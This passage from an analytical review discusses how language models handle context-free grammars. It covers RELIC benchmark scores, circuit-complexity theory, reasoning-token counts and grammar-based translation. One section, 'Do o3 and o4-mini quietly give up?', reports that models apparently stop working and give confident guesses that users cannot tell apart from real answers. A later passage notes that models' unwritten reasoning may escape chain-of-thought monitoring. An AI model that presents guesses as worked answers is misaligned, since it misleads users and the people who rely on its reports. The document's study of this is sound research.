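This is why Finlayson and colleagues used perf@90, the share of expressions on which the model reaches 90% accuracy, as their main measure. It also weights every expression equally, however many test strings the expression has. Lucky guesses are less likely to affect the result, since a model guessing on 20 strings has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting at least 18 right.

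A high threshold only makes sense if the labels are reliable, as they are for regular expressions. If a judge wrongly failed a fifth of correct answers, even a perfect model would score about 80% on a typical specification and miss the threshold.

The threshold is arbitrary, and perf@90 treats 89% accuracy the same as 50%. The metric also needs balanced classes. With 50 positive and 500 negative strings, a model could pass by always answering "No", so Finlayson and colleagues balanced the test strings for each expression. Petty and colleagues report averages for RELIC rather than the share of grammars above a threshold, although they could calculate that share from the up to 1,000 labelled strings they have per grammar.

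## How language models score as grammars and strings grow

Petty and colleagues tested eight language models on RELIC-500. Its 200 grammars each have fewer than 500 of each kind of symbol and rule, and its strings are up to 50 tokens long. If premise 2 is right, scores should fall as grammars and strings grow. The better models' scores do fall, but some kinds of rule affect them much more than others.

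### The eight models

In April 2025, Petty and colleagues ran five OpenAI models: three sizes of GPT-4.1, and o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to write a hidden chain of thought before answering. The other three models they tested are small ones that anyone can download: two versions of Google's Gemma 3, with one and four billion parameters, and a seven-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, trained to imitate the full-size model.

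| Model | Maximum strings per grammar | Balanced accuracy (%) | Macro F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 200 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,000 | 63.4 | 57.5 |
| o4-mini | 1,000 | 59.2 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1,000 | 54.1 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 53.9 | 48.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 200 | 48.8 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 200 | 48.7 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 200 | 47.9 | 29.6 |

The best model, o3, answered about 30% of the questions wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. The three small models scored about as well as a model that always gives the same answer (50% and 33.3% on a balanced test), so they could have done as well without reading the grammar.

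The DeepSeek model's score may reflect its 2,048-token limit as much as its ability. A complete CYK table for a 50-token string has 1,275 entries, so the limit allows fewer than two tokens per entry. OpenAI's models had no set limit.

To save money, Petty and colleagues gave o3 and the small models at most two strings of each length and type per grammar, while the other models got up to ten. The smaller samples hardly affect the overall averages, which still come from tens of thousands of answers, but they make the scores for individual grammars less precise. If o3 gets 70% of 200 strings right, the standard error is about three percentage points, compared with one and a half for 1,000 strings.

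Petty and colleagues' standard errors for accuracy are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1's is 4.5 points, although it answered well over 100,000 questions. An average over 200 grammars can't have a standard error above about 3.5 points, because accuracy on each grammar must fall between 0 and 100%. Petty and colleagues probably averaged over the 100 combinations of string length and type instead. In that case, the 4.5 points mostly reflect how differently GPT-4.1 did on positive and negative strings, and are little use for judging whether one model is better than another.

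### More rules

Some of the eight models were very accurate on small grammars, but all eight fell to chance or below as the number of nonlexical rules (those that replace a symbol with two others) approached 500. Each doubling of the number of rules lowered scores by roughly the same number of points. For o3, the published regression implies a drop of seven or eight points per doubling for strings of average length.

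The next table shows how each model's macro F1 on a grammar correlates with the logarithms of four counts. A correlation of −1 would mean that F1 falls in an exact straight line as the logarithm rises, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

| Model | Nonlexical rules | Nonterminals | Lexical rules | Terminals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | −0.79 | −0.60 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| o3 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −0.22 | −0.12 |
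| Gemma 3 4B | −0.61 | −0.49 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.59 | −0.52 | −0.37 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.57 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | −0.38 | −0.43 | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

GPT-4.1 nano did slightly better on grammars with more terminals, nonterminals and lexical rules, so Petty and colleagues overstate their result when they write that every model does worse as each of the four counts grows. For the five models with the strongest correlations, the number of nonlexical rules clearly matters most.

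A possible reason is that, in the CYK algorithm, each additional nonlexical rule adds 20,825 tests for a 50-token string, while each additional lexical rule adds only 50. The total number of rules is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, because most of a large grammar's rules may be lexical. By analogy, a handbook would become only slightly harder to follow with a longer glossary, but much harder with more clauses that refer to other clauses.

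The correlations in the nonterminal column show that models tend to score lower on grammars with more nonterminals. These grammars also tend to have more nonlexical rules, but that overlap alone would produce a correlation of only about −0.24 for o4-mini, and the actual correlation is −0.60. RELIC-500 therefore does not support the earlier suggestion that a grammar with many rules for each nonterminal might be especially hard because the model has to choose between similar rules. If that were so, spreading the same number of rules over more nonterminals should raise scores. However, RELIC-500 was not designed to test this.

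Macro F1 is more strongly correlated with the number of rules than accuracy is. For o3, the correlation with nonlexical rules is −0.75 for F1 and −0.40 for accuracy. Squaring these gives the share of variation between grammars that the number of nonlexical rules accounts for, about 56% for F1 and 16% for accuracy. Macro F1 also falls when a model's answers become more one-sided, so part of its decline probably comes from models giving the same answer more often on large grammars. This is clearest for Gemma 3 4B, whose accuracy was close to chance and barely related to the number of rules (−0.19), while its F1 fell considerably.

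Petty and colleagues say in the abstract of the 2025 conference version that accuracy "can be reliably predicted" from the complexity of the grammar and the string. That seems overstated for the grammar, since they found that GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and o3 had quite different accuracies on grammars of similar complexity.

### Longer strings

Accuracy also falls as strings get longer, most sharply somewhere between 5 and 15 tokens, depending on the model. The extra tokens lengthen the prompt only slightly, since the rules take up most of it, but they greatly increase the work required. A 5-token string has 20 combinations of a span and a place to split it, and a 15-token string has 560.

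Petty and colleagues support this with a regression of accuracy on the model, the number of nonlexical rules and the string length. They call the effect of length highly significant, but it is unclear whether the published coefficients are each model's own slope or the difference between its slope and that of GPT-4.1 nano, the baseline.

If they are the models' own slopes, length had no significant effect on o3 or GPT-4.1 mini, and five other models became more accurate on longer strings. This contradicts the plots in the same paper. If they are differences from GPT-4.1 nano, a tenfold increase in length cost o3 about 28 points and GPT-4.1 mini about 26, with hardly any effect on the smaller Gemma model and the DeepSeek model. That fits the plots much better, so it is probably what the table means. (For the number of rules, the ambiguity makes little difference, because GPT-4.1 nano's slope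 is close to zero.)

The regression also shows that adding rules lowers scores more when the string is long. This is expected because the computation needed for parsing grows with the number of rules times roughly the cube of the string's length.

### Leaning towards "Yes" or "No"

The models failed in opposite ways, which balanced accuracy doesn't show. GPT-4.1 nano and mini were much more accurate on positive strings than on negative ones. They answered "Yes" more often as strings got longer, and at 50 tokens they accepted nearly everything. GPT-4.1 answered "No" to most strings at every length. o3 and o4-mini were also more accurate on negative strings.

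This helps to explain why GPT-4.1 scored almost ten points below the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. A model that rejects nearly every string scores close to 50%, however capable it is. GPT-4.1's low score shows that it rarely recognised a valid string, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini is better at applying rules in general.

A model with similar accuracy and macro F1, like o3 with 70.4 and 70.1, can still lean substantially toward one label. For example, a model that classifies 80% of negative strings and 60% of positive strings correctly has a balanced accuracy of 70% and a macro F1 of 69.7%.

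Most models also tended to answer "No" to short strings. Some of those answers were correct because one-token strings are always negative under the published procedure. For longer strings, a tendency to answer "No" could come from an incomplete search. A model that fails to find a derivation may conclude that none exists, which is right for every negative string but wrong for every positive string whose derivation it missed. RELIC's random negatives are also easy to reject. It isn't possible to tell these explanations apart from the scores alone.

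The direction of the errors matters when a model checks documents against a handbook. A model like GPT-4.1 mini would approve long documents that break the rules, while one like GPT-4.1 would reject documents that comply.

### Whether models find the same grammars hard

Because grammars of similar complexity varied so much in difficulty, Petty and colleagues checked whether the same ones were hard for every model. They divided the grammars into five groups by number of rules, so that size would not dominate the result, and ranked the grammars in each group by each model's accuracy. They then measured how closely each pair of models agreed in their rankings. They did the same for individual strings, grouped by length.

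Most models broadly agreed with one another, but GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini agreed with each other and tended to disagree with the rest. Both the agreement and the disagreement increased with grammar size and string length.

If models from different companies struggle with the same grammars, the difficulty probably lies in the grammars and not in quirks of one model's training. That would be good for RELIC as a test, because its grammars would differ in difficulty in ways that the number of rules doesn't capture, even if nobody has yet worked out what makes some harder than others.

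However, shared answering habits could produce the same pattern. If two models always answered "No", the same strings would be hard for both, since each would get every positive string wrong, while a model that always answered "Yes" would have exactly the opposite results. Petty and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini differ from the other six models, but it applies equally to the agreement among those six. Shared habits would also explain why the correlations get stronger on harder questions, where models guess more and their habits affect more of the answers.

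The same problem can affect the ranking of grammars if the accuracies behind it are not balanced. Some grammars have fewer positive strings than others, and a model that leans towards "No" will do better on those. Comparing the models on positive and negative strings separately would show how far they still agree on which grammars are hard. Until someone does that, their agreement is only weak evidence that certain grammars are inherently hard.

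### Fine-tuning two small models

The small models might have failed because they didn't understand the prompt. To test this, Petty and colleagues fine-tuned the two Gemma models on RELIC questions with the correct answers. They chose 100 grammars at random and used 80% of the data for training and 20% for validation. They stopped after five passes through the data because the models began to do worse on the validation questions after that. They repeated this with five random seeds for each model.

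Neither model improved significantly. Petty and colleagues conclude that the models' poor performance is not mainly due to failing to work out the task from a single prompt.

The experiment is good evidence against a simple version of that explanation, in which the models could already judge strings in a single step and had only misunderstood the question or the answer format. Training on thousands of examples should have corrected such a misunderstanding. The experiment also suggests that superficial cues, such as string length or repeated sequences, are not very easy to exploit, since the models had ample opportunity to learn them during training. Larger models might still be able to exploit them.

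But the training examples contained only the final "Yes" or "No", so the models learned to answer immediately, without working through a derivation. Petty and colleagues cite theoretical results which imply that a transformer that answers immediately can't solve context-free recognition in general, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. A model that could parse short strings step by step might therefore gain nothing from this training, or even stop working step by step. The experiment can't show how training on full derivations would affect a model, which Petty and colleagues suggest testing next, and it says very little about larger models.

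In *Neuro-symbolic Syntactic Parsing*, Zanzotto, Ranaldi and Satta (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, to write out complete CYK tables for strings from one very simple grammar. They trained the models on 3,000 strings and measured how many table entries each model got right. On the full test set, the smaller model had an F1 score of 0.31 and the larger one 0.33. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, with no extra training and only a few examples in its prompt, scored 0.72 on strings of five to eight tokens.

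Worked solutions don't automatically teach a small model to parse. The fine-tuned models did far worse on short strings than on long ones, with F1 scores of 0.07 and 0.01 on strings of five to eight tokens. The larger model produced only 0.4% of the correct entries for these strings. Zanzotto and colleagues think the models memorised how tables begin instead of learning the algorithm. But short strings are strictly easier to parse, so an unsuitable training set or trouble with the output format could also be responsible. The researchers fine-tuned the Qwen models on only one grammar, so the results don't show whether such training would help a model apply a new one.

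### Newer models

All eight models in the RELIC experiment are long superseded. The journal version by Petty and colleagues, published in July 2026, contains only the original runs, and nobody appears to have published RELIC scores for a newer model. We therefore can't tell from the published scores how well the strongest current models perform, or conclude that language models in general fall to chance at 500 rules.

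Tests of somewhat newer models on related tasks give mixed results. In their paper on the five-billion-token *Reasoning Core* dataset, Sileo and colleagues report that all their tasks, including parsing with arbitrary context-free grammars, were challenging for GPT-5, which failed more often on the harder version of most of them. They tested it at a medium reasoning setting on 200 questions per task and difficulty level. In a difficult setting in *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026), robot programs had nesting up to ten levels deep and arbitrary tokens in place of keywords. Qwen3-235B correctly judged the validity of 92% of these programs, and GPT-5.2 75%. But the grammars in that paper all have the structure of an ordinary programming language and far fewer rules than RELIC's largest.

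The most direct hint comes from *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026), a translation experiment by some of the same researchers. When neither language had grammatical agreement, GPT-5 translated 99.6% of strings exactly right with the smallest grammars (size 25) and 72.9% with grammars of size 10,000. Translation scores can't be converted into recognition scores, and a large grammar with a regular design may require much less search than a random one. Still, GPT-5 did far better than guessing with grammars many times larger than those on which every model in RELIC failed.

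## What models' reasoning effort reveals about their method

Computer scientists know roughly how the work needed to check whether a string fits a grammar grows with the string's length. Petty and colleagues use this to predict how much a model's reasoning should lengthen as strings get longer if it applies the grammar's rules properly. A model whose reasoning gets shorter instead has probably stopped applying them. The check requires only the number of tokens in a response, which OpenAI reports even for models whose reasoning it hides.

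### What a transformer can do in one step

A transformer produces each token by passing the whole text through a fixed number of layers. Theorists compare this to a circuit, a network of simple gates arranged in layers. All the gates in a layer work at once, so the number of layers determines how long the circuit takes. Three classes of problems matter here, all solvable by circuits in which the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

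| Class | Number of layers | Gates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Fixed | Any number of inputs, including majority votes | Does a string contain more a's than b's? |
| NC1 | Grows with the logarithm of the input length | Two inputs at most | Running a finite automaton |
| AC1 | Grows with the logarithm of the input length | Any number of inputs | Recognition with a grammar like RELIC's |

Each class contains the ones above it. Most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it.

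*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0, if its arithmetic precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Intuitively, transformers do as much as possible in parallel, which makes them fast to train but leaves few sequential steps. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought put them inside TC0. RELIC's task is at least as hard as every problem in NC1, so unless TC0 and NC1 are the same, no transformer can solve it at every length by answering immediately.

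A chain of thought removes this limit, because the model can store intermediate results in its text and read them back. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. Their proof assumes an idealised form of attention, which a transformer uses to look up earlier text. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a similar result for the softmax attention that real models use, with low-precision arithmetic.

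Petty and colleagues get one of these results wrong. They write that transformers with linearly many reasoning steps are in NC1, citing Merrill and Sabharwal. But Merrill and Sabharwal prove that such transformers can solve some of the hardest problems in NC1, not that they are limited to NC1. These transformers can also simulate any Turing machine that runs in linear time. If every problem solvable in linear time were in NC1, a standard argument would put every problem solvable in polynomial time there too, which hardly any theorist believes.

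Two classifications of context-free recognition are also compatible because they cover different kinds of grammar. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the problem, with the grammar as part of the input, as P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Petty and colleagues place their task in the easier class AC1. They explain in their 2025 version that rules that produce the empty string make the problem P-complete, and that RELIC's grammars have no such rules.

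### How many reasoning tokens a sound method needs

Standard parsing algorithms take time proportional to G·ℓ³, where G is the grammar size and ℓ is the length of the string. Petty and colleagues convert this into a range for the number of reasoning tokens, from on the order of G·ℓ^1.7 to on the order of G·ℓ⁶. For a fixed grammar, a string five times as long would take about 15 times as many tokens at the lower end and 15,625 times as many at the upper end.

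They don't show the derivation, but they cite a result by Merrill and Sabharwal that works in both directions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, and writing n for the length of the whole input,

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) is the set that a transformer can solve with t reasoning tokens.

The upper end probably comes from the left half. Textbook running times are for a computer that can jump to any place in its memory. A Turing machine has to move along its tape, which can square the number of steps, so ℓ³ becomes ℓ⁶. But squaring G·ℓ³ gives G²·ℓ⁶, so the published bound seems to lack a factor of G.

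Newer theory puts the upper end much lower. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that some idealised transformers can run ordinary algorithms directly, with a small overhead that grows like a power of a logarithm. One of their designs gets slightly wider as the input grows, and another reasons in vectors instead of words. For such models, parsing would take about G·ℓ³ tokens, ignoring logarithmic factors.

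The lower end is less well supported. By the right half of the formula, a model that could parse with t tokens would give us a Turing machine that parses in about t² + n² steps. If parsing required ℓ³ steps, a long enough string would need at least about ℓ^1.5 tokens, so it is unclear where 1.7 comes from. The factor for the grammar would also be √G, not G. Faster parsing algorithms exist in theory, with an exponent of about 2.37 instead of 3, which would lower the bound to about ℓ^1.2.

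Even that assumes that nobody will find a faster parser. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude only that linearly many tokens are too few for some context-free languages, unless parsing is possible in roughly quadratic time. Proving this without the condition would be a major discovery. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that several problems, such as multiplication, need a number of tokens at least roughly proportional to the input length. It also shows that a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine using about as many tokens as the machine takes steps. A proof that parsing needs more than linearly many tokens would therefore prove that no Turing machine can parse in linear time, and researchers have almost no lower bounds of this kind for specific problems.

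In theory, if a model writes out a known parsing method, the length of its output should rise steeply with the length of the string. The exact exponents matter little for RELIC, because the models' token use eventually fell.

The two versions of the paper also present the theory differently. In the introduction to the 2025 version, Petty and colleagues call the task "likely beyond the capabilities of transformers" and describe the low scores as in line with theoretical expectations. In the 2026 version, they write that transformers are capable of the task when their chains of thought can vary in length. The mathematics hardly changed, since they had already explained in a later section of the 2025 version that the limit applies only without a chain of thought. But the older framing suggests that a low score reflects a limit of the architecture, while the newer one suggests that the model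 didn't do enough work.

### Token use peaks early

For all five OpenAI models, the average number of tokens rises with string length and then falls. It peaks at length 4 for GPT-4.1 nano, 6 for GPT-4.1 mini, 8 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and 12 for o3. Petty and colleagues report that each peak is roughly 10% of the model's token limit. They set no limit for these models, so they presumably mean the longest response OpenAI allows, which is 32,768 tokens for the GPT-4.1 models and 100,000 for o3 and o4-mini. If so, o3 averaged about 10,000 tokens at its peak.

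The paper plots the measurements against a cubic curve fitted to the points before each peak. For GPT-4.1 nano, that leaves at most four points. The paper also reports that token use grew more slowly than linearly before it fell, so the cubic curve doesn't describe even the early part well. The models may rarely have written out a full search even for short strings, or every response may include some fixed-length text, such as a restatement of the task, that hides the growth.

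In the CYK algorithm, a string of 12 tokens has 286 combinations of a span and a place to split it. If o3's token use had kept growing in proportion to this number, it would have stayed within the limit up to a length of about 25, where there are 2,600 combinations. A 50-token string would have required around 730,000 tokens, seven times the limit.

Petty and colleagues say that the best reasoning models could succeed on the hard questions with better strategies. This is plausible for strings a little longer than 12 tokens, where o3 had plenty of room left for more reasoning. It is doubtful for the longest strings, unless o3 could write its work much more compactly.

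### From derivations to guesses

The GPT-4.1 models show their reasoning, so Petty and colleagues could use the GPT-5 labels described earlier to check whether the method changed when the token counts fell. A response was labeled rule-based only if it contained a full derivation or rigorously ruled one out. It was labeled heuristic if it appealed to something like the length of the string, or to the existence of certain rules without checking whether they could combine. A third label covered responses that proposed a program.

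For all three models, the share of rule-based responses peaks at very short lengths, then drops quickly near the length where token use peaks. In the 2025 version, the models were already mostly guessing by a length of about 10.

GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 83% of only 62 responses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 91%. The 83% is also slightly inflated, since the researchers chose GPT-5 over o4-mini for doing better on these same responses. They don't report how many of the 62 were heuristic. If most were, a judge that always answered "heuristic" would agree with people fairly often.

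The 2025 version used o4-mini as the judge. Whenever o4-mini disagreed with the annotators, it had labelled a response heuristic and they had labelled it rule-based. GPT-5 may err the other way, but the shift towards guessing appears with both judges, so it is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

In one successful response, GPT-4.1 mini analyzed the string "t30 t24 t24 t23 t4" discussed earlier. It listed all four places where the first split could fall, looked up the rules for both parts, wrote out the derivation and answered "Yes".

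The small DeepSeek model failed on a much longer string, which began "t75 t104". It sensibly planned to break the string down by the rules, but then switched to counting the tokens and got the number wrong. Returning to the rules, it found that S becomes NT97 NT1 and that NT97 can produce t75. It also found the rule NT1 → t1 and concluded that the second token had to be t1. It briefly considered whether NT1 might expand in some other way, but didn't pursue this and answered "No". The string was valid, but the model had treated one rule for NT1 as the only one.

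The reasoning a model writes out may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. Petty and colleagues think this risk is low in their experiments, because earlier studies found misleading reasoning mostly where the prompt or the training pushed a model towards a particular answer, and Petty and colleagues' prompt contains no examples that could do so.

### Do o3 and o4-mini quietly give up?

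Petty and colleagues argue that o3 and o4-mini must also be guessing on long strings, since their token use falls as it does for the GPT-4.1 models, which visibly guess. They call this "quiet quitting." The user receives a confident "Yes" or "No" and can't tell that the model guessed instead of working out the answer.

The prompt offers no way to answer "I don't know", which makes a model less likely to say that it hasn't finished. A model could still do so in the text before its answer, but Petty and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

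The published scores allow a rough test of whether the models were guessing blindly. Suppose that a model was perfect on all strings up to the length where its token use peaks, and that every length counts equally towards its score. Its accuracy on longer strings must then have been at least:

| Model | Length at peak | Lowest possible accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 4 | 50% |
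| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 | 45% |
| o4-mini | 8 | 51% |
| o3 | 12 | 61% |

In o3's case, for example, lengths 1 to 12 make up 24% of the 50 lengths. If o3 had perfect accuracy at those lengths and 50% accuracy at the rest, it would score 62% overall, but it scored 70.4%.

After its peak, o3 did better than chance. It may have kept parsing some strings properly, especially with small grammars, while giving up on a growing share of the rest. The average token count would fall in that case too. Or it may have made informed guesses, like GPT-4.1 mini, which also beat chance on longer strings. o4-mini's score is compatible with almost pure guessing. Comparing the number of tokens in each response with whether the answer was right would help distinguish these cases.

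A model can validly reject most of RELIC's random negatives by finding a single violation, without building a whole table. If it had a 20% chance of finding a violation at each position, it would need to check about five positions on average, however long the string was. Token use on negative strings would then level off as strings get longer, and could even fall slightly if violations are easier to spot in long strings.

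Quick rejection can't explain a fall in reasoning effort on positive strings. Even without any search, deriving a string of ℓ tokens in a RELIC grammar takes 2ℓ − 1 steps, which is 23 for 12 tokens and 99 for 50. A model that writes out derivations must therefore write more for longer positive strings. Petty and colleagues report only the average over positive and negative strings, so their curves can't show how much of the fall comes from quick rejections. Quick rejection is unlikely to be the main cause for the GPT-4.1 models, since a rigorous rejection should have counted as rule-based.

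Developers have good reason to shorten models' reasoning, because tokens cost money and take time to generate. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to do it, including training on shortened reasoning chains and rewarding a model for brevity. A model trained this way might learn to stop when more reasoning is unlikely to improve its answer.

RELIC would encourage a model to give up and guess. A guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so careful work can raise the chance of success by at most 50 percentage points. Careful work can also go wrong. If a model gets each entry in a CYK table right 99.9% of the time, it has only a 28% chance of completing all 1,275 entries for a 50-token string without an error. The RELIC results don't show whether OpenAI trained o3 to be brief. If it did, that would explain why o3 gives up, but o3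 would still be giving users answers without doing the work behind them.

A transformer computes inside its layers every time it produces a token, and no token count measures how much of the problem it solves there. This unwritten reasoning differs from o3's reasoning chains, which OpenAI hides but which still consist of tokens that Petty and colleagues could count.

The number of steps in an ordinary algorithm can be a poor guide to how many tokens a transformer needs. To check whether every bit in a string is 1, Amiri and colleagues note, a Turing machine has to read the bits one by one, but a transformer can look for a 0 anywhere in the string with a single attention operation, without writing any reasoning tokens. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* proves that a transformer could recognize context-free languages without written reasoning if it repeated some of its layers more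 often for longer strings and had enough blank tokens to use as working space. The general construction needs on the order of N⁶ blank tokens for a string of length N, but N³ is enough for languages whose strings never have more than one parse tree. For a 50-token string, ignoring constant factors, that is 15.6 billion blank tokens in the general case and 125,000 in the second.

Unwritten reasoning also seems to increase as models improve. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Token counts may therefore be weaker evidence of a newer model's method than they were of o3's.

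This objection is weaker for the models in RELIC, because their accuracy fell along with their token use. If o3 had been parsing long strings inside its layers, it would have kept getting them right. It may have done some of the parsing that way, but not enough to make up for the steps it stopped writing out. The objection would matter much more for a model that scored well with few tokens, since it might be parsing efficiently or exploiting a weakness in the test.

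### When token use does keep up

For comparison, Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on three problems with inputs of increasing size: deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, finding numbers that add up to a multiple of a given number, and finding a path through a network. They prove that the number of reasoning tokens each problem requires grows at least linearly with input size, in a simplified model of a transformer that limits how much information can reach each new token. GPT-5.2's token use did grow about linearly, and it got nearly every answer right. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy quickly fell to chance. On easier problems, such as finding the largest number in a list, it did well without reasoning, and its token use didn't grow with input size.

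Token use therefore doesn't have to fall. However, linear growth is far less than parsing requires, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would increase its token use enough on RELIC.

In the same study, Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and told it to count the ones in a string step by step. It often gave up, either refusing outright or jumping straight to a wrong total. With hidden reasoning switched on, it solved the same problem almost perfectly, so it was evidently capable of the method. On the other two problems, a written chain of 200 words was enough for near-perfect accuracy even at the largest size, far less than the model used when it reasoned freely. A high token count can include a lot of unnecessary text, so a model that uses fewer tokens isn't always doing less useful work.

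### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) had found a similar pattern in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple. They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle of adjustable size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution algorithm in the prompt did not prevent the collapse. This last result is relevant to instruction following because the models only needed to carry out an exact procedure they had been given.

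Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that much of the collapse came from the test. The models had to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2^N − 1 moves with N disks. That is 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15, which is too many for the models' output limits. In some responses, the models wrote that they were stopping to avoid excessive length. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people can't all get across under the rules in a boat that holds three. The scoring still counted these as failures. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they could write it.

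The output limit explains failures at 15 disks much better than failures at 8, where the solution takes only 255 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles and let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single response had to be long. The models still began to fail at around 8 disks. On solvable river crossings, they succeeded even with more than 100 pairs. Lawsen was therefore right about the impossible puzzles and partly right about the output limit, which does not explain all of the Tower of Hanoi failures.

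RELIC avoids the two clearest faults, because its final answer is a single word, however long the string is, and every question has a correct answer. The reasoning still has to fit within the limit, which is a real obstacle for the longest strings and largest grammars, but not for o3 at a length of 13. Both studies raise the harder question of why a model stops early. In the Tower of Hanoi, some models wrote that they were stopping because the answer would be too long. If o3 wrote anything similar about RELIC, it is in the reasoning that OpenAI withholds.

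## Producing text under a grammar: translation and code

Writing text that obeys a grammar is closer to most instruction-following tasks than judging a finished string is, and a model can rarely do it by guessing. Mistakes are also easier to interpret, because a wrong translation shows which words are wrong or out of place, while a wrong "No" doesn't show which rule the model missed.

Checking the answers is harder, because a written specification usually allows many outputs. A researcher can design the task so that only one output is correct, or accept any output and have programs parse and run it. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen compare each translation with a single correct answer. Li and colleagues instead parse and run programs that models write for a simulated robot.

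### Grammars in pairs

A pair of grammars with matched rules, like the one in the earlier translation example, is called a synchronous context-free grammar. Its rules have the form

A → ⟨α, β⟩

where α is what A becomes in the source language and β is what it becomes in the target language. Every nonterminal in α has a partner in β. When a rule replaces a nonterminal on one side, its other half replaces the partner. A derivation starts with the pair ⟨S, S⟩ and ends with a pair of sentences, so the grammar defines a set of translations:

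T(G) = { (s, t) : ⟨S, S⟩ ⇒* ⟨s, t⟩ }

Petty, Goe and Linzen illustrate this with five rules for a fragment of English and Japanese:

| Symbol | English half | Japanese half |
|---|---|---|
| S | NP VP | NP VP |
| VP | VB NP | NP VB |
| NP | I | watashi wa |
| NP | the box | hako wo |
| VB | open | akemasu |

The derivation of "I open the box" produces its translation at the same time:

```
S                   S
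NP VP               NP VP
I VP                watashi wa VP
I VB NP             watashi wa NP VB
I open NP           watashi wa NP akemasu
I open the box      watashi wa hako wo akemasu
```

Only the rule for VP changes the order, by putting the verb after its object in Japanese.

A program generates both languages for the test. In the published sample prompt, the model must translate "sirlob rofxew livhuj", which consists of a subject, a verb and an object. The rules pair these words with "zatpuj", "tuvrol" and "vacfaq", respectively. Two other rules put the subject last and the object before the verb, so the correct answer is "vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj". The model may reason in any way, but it gets no sample translations.

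### A larger grammar mostly means a longer word list

Petty, Goe and Linzen tested three sizes of GPT-5 and three sizes of Gemma 3, with grammars of 25 to 10,000 rules and sentences of 3 to 50 words. In their main experiment on size, the source language put the verb before the object and the target language put it after. These are the percentages of sentences that the GPT-5 models translated exactly right:

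| Rules | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7 | 97.5 | 4.6 |
| 117 | 97.9 | 94.6 | 2.9 |
| 837 | 91.2 | 57.5 | 0.8 |
| 4,037 | 75.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| 8,037 | 48.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The Gemma models didn't get a single sentence right in this experiment. (All the scores are multiples of 1/240, so each presumably comes from 240 sentences, which makes the sampling error six points or less.)

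Petty, Goe and Linzen conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of more rules and applying them correctly over longer derivations. However, these grammars seem to grow almost entirely in vocabulary. The sample prompt has 57 rules, of which 26 determine sentence structure, 11 introduce function words such as articles and pronouns, and 20 introduce verbs, nouns, names and adjectives. The first two groups total 37 rules, and every grammar size in this experiment is 37 plus a round number, such as 20, 80, 800 or 8,000. The larger grammars therefore apparently have the same 26 structural rules and a larger vocabulary.

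This helps explain why GPT-5 could handle thousands of rules here when every model in RELIC failed with 500. Translating a short sentence with the largest grammar means finding a few dictionary entries among 8,000, which is close to a needle-in-a-haystack test, whereas in RELIC any rule might matter.

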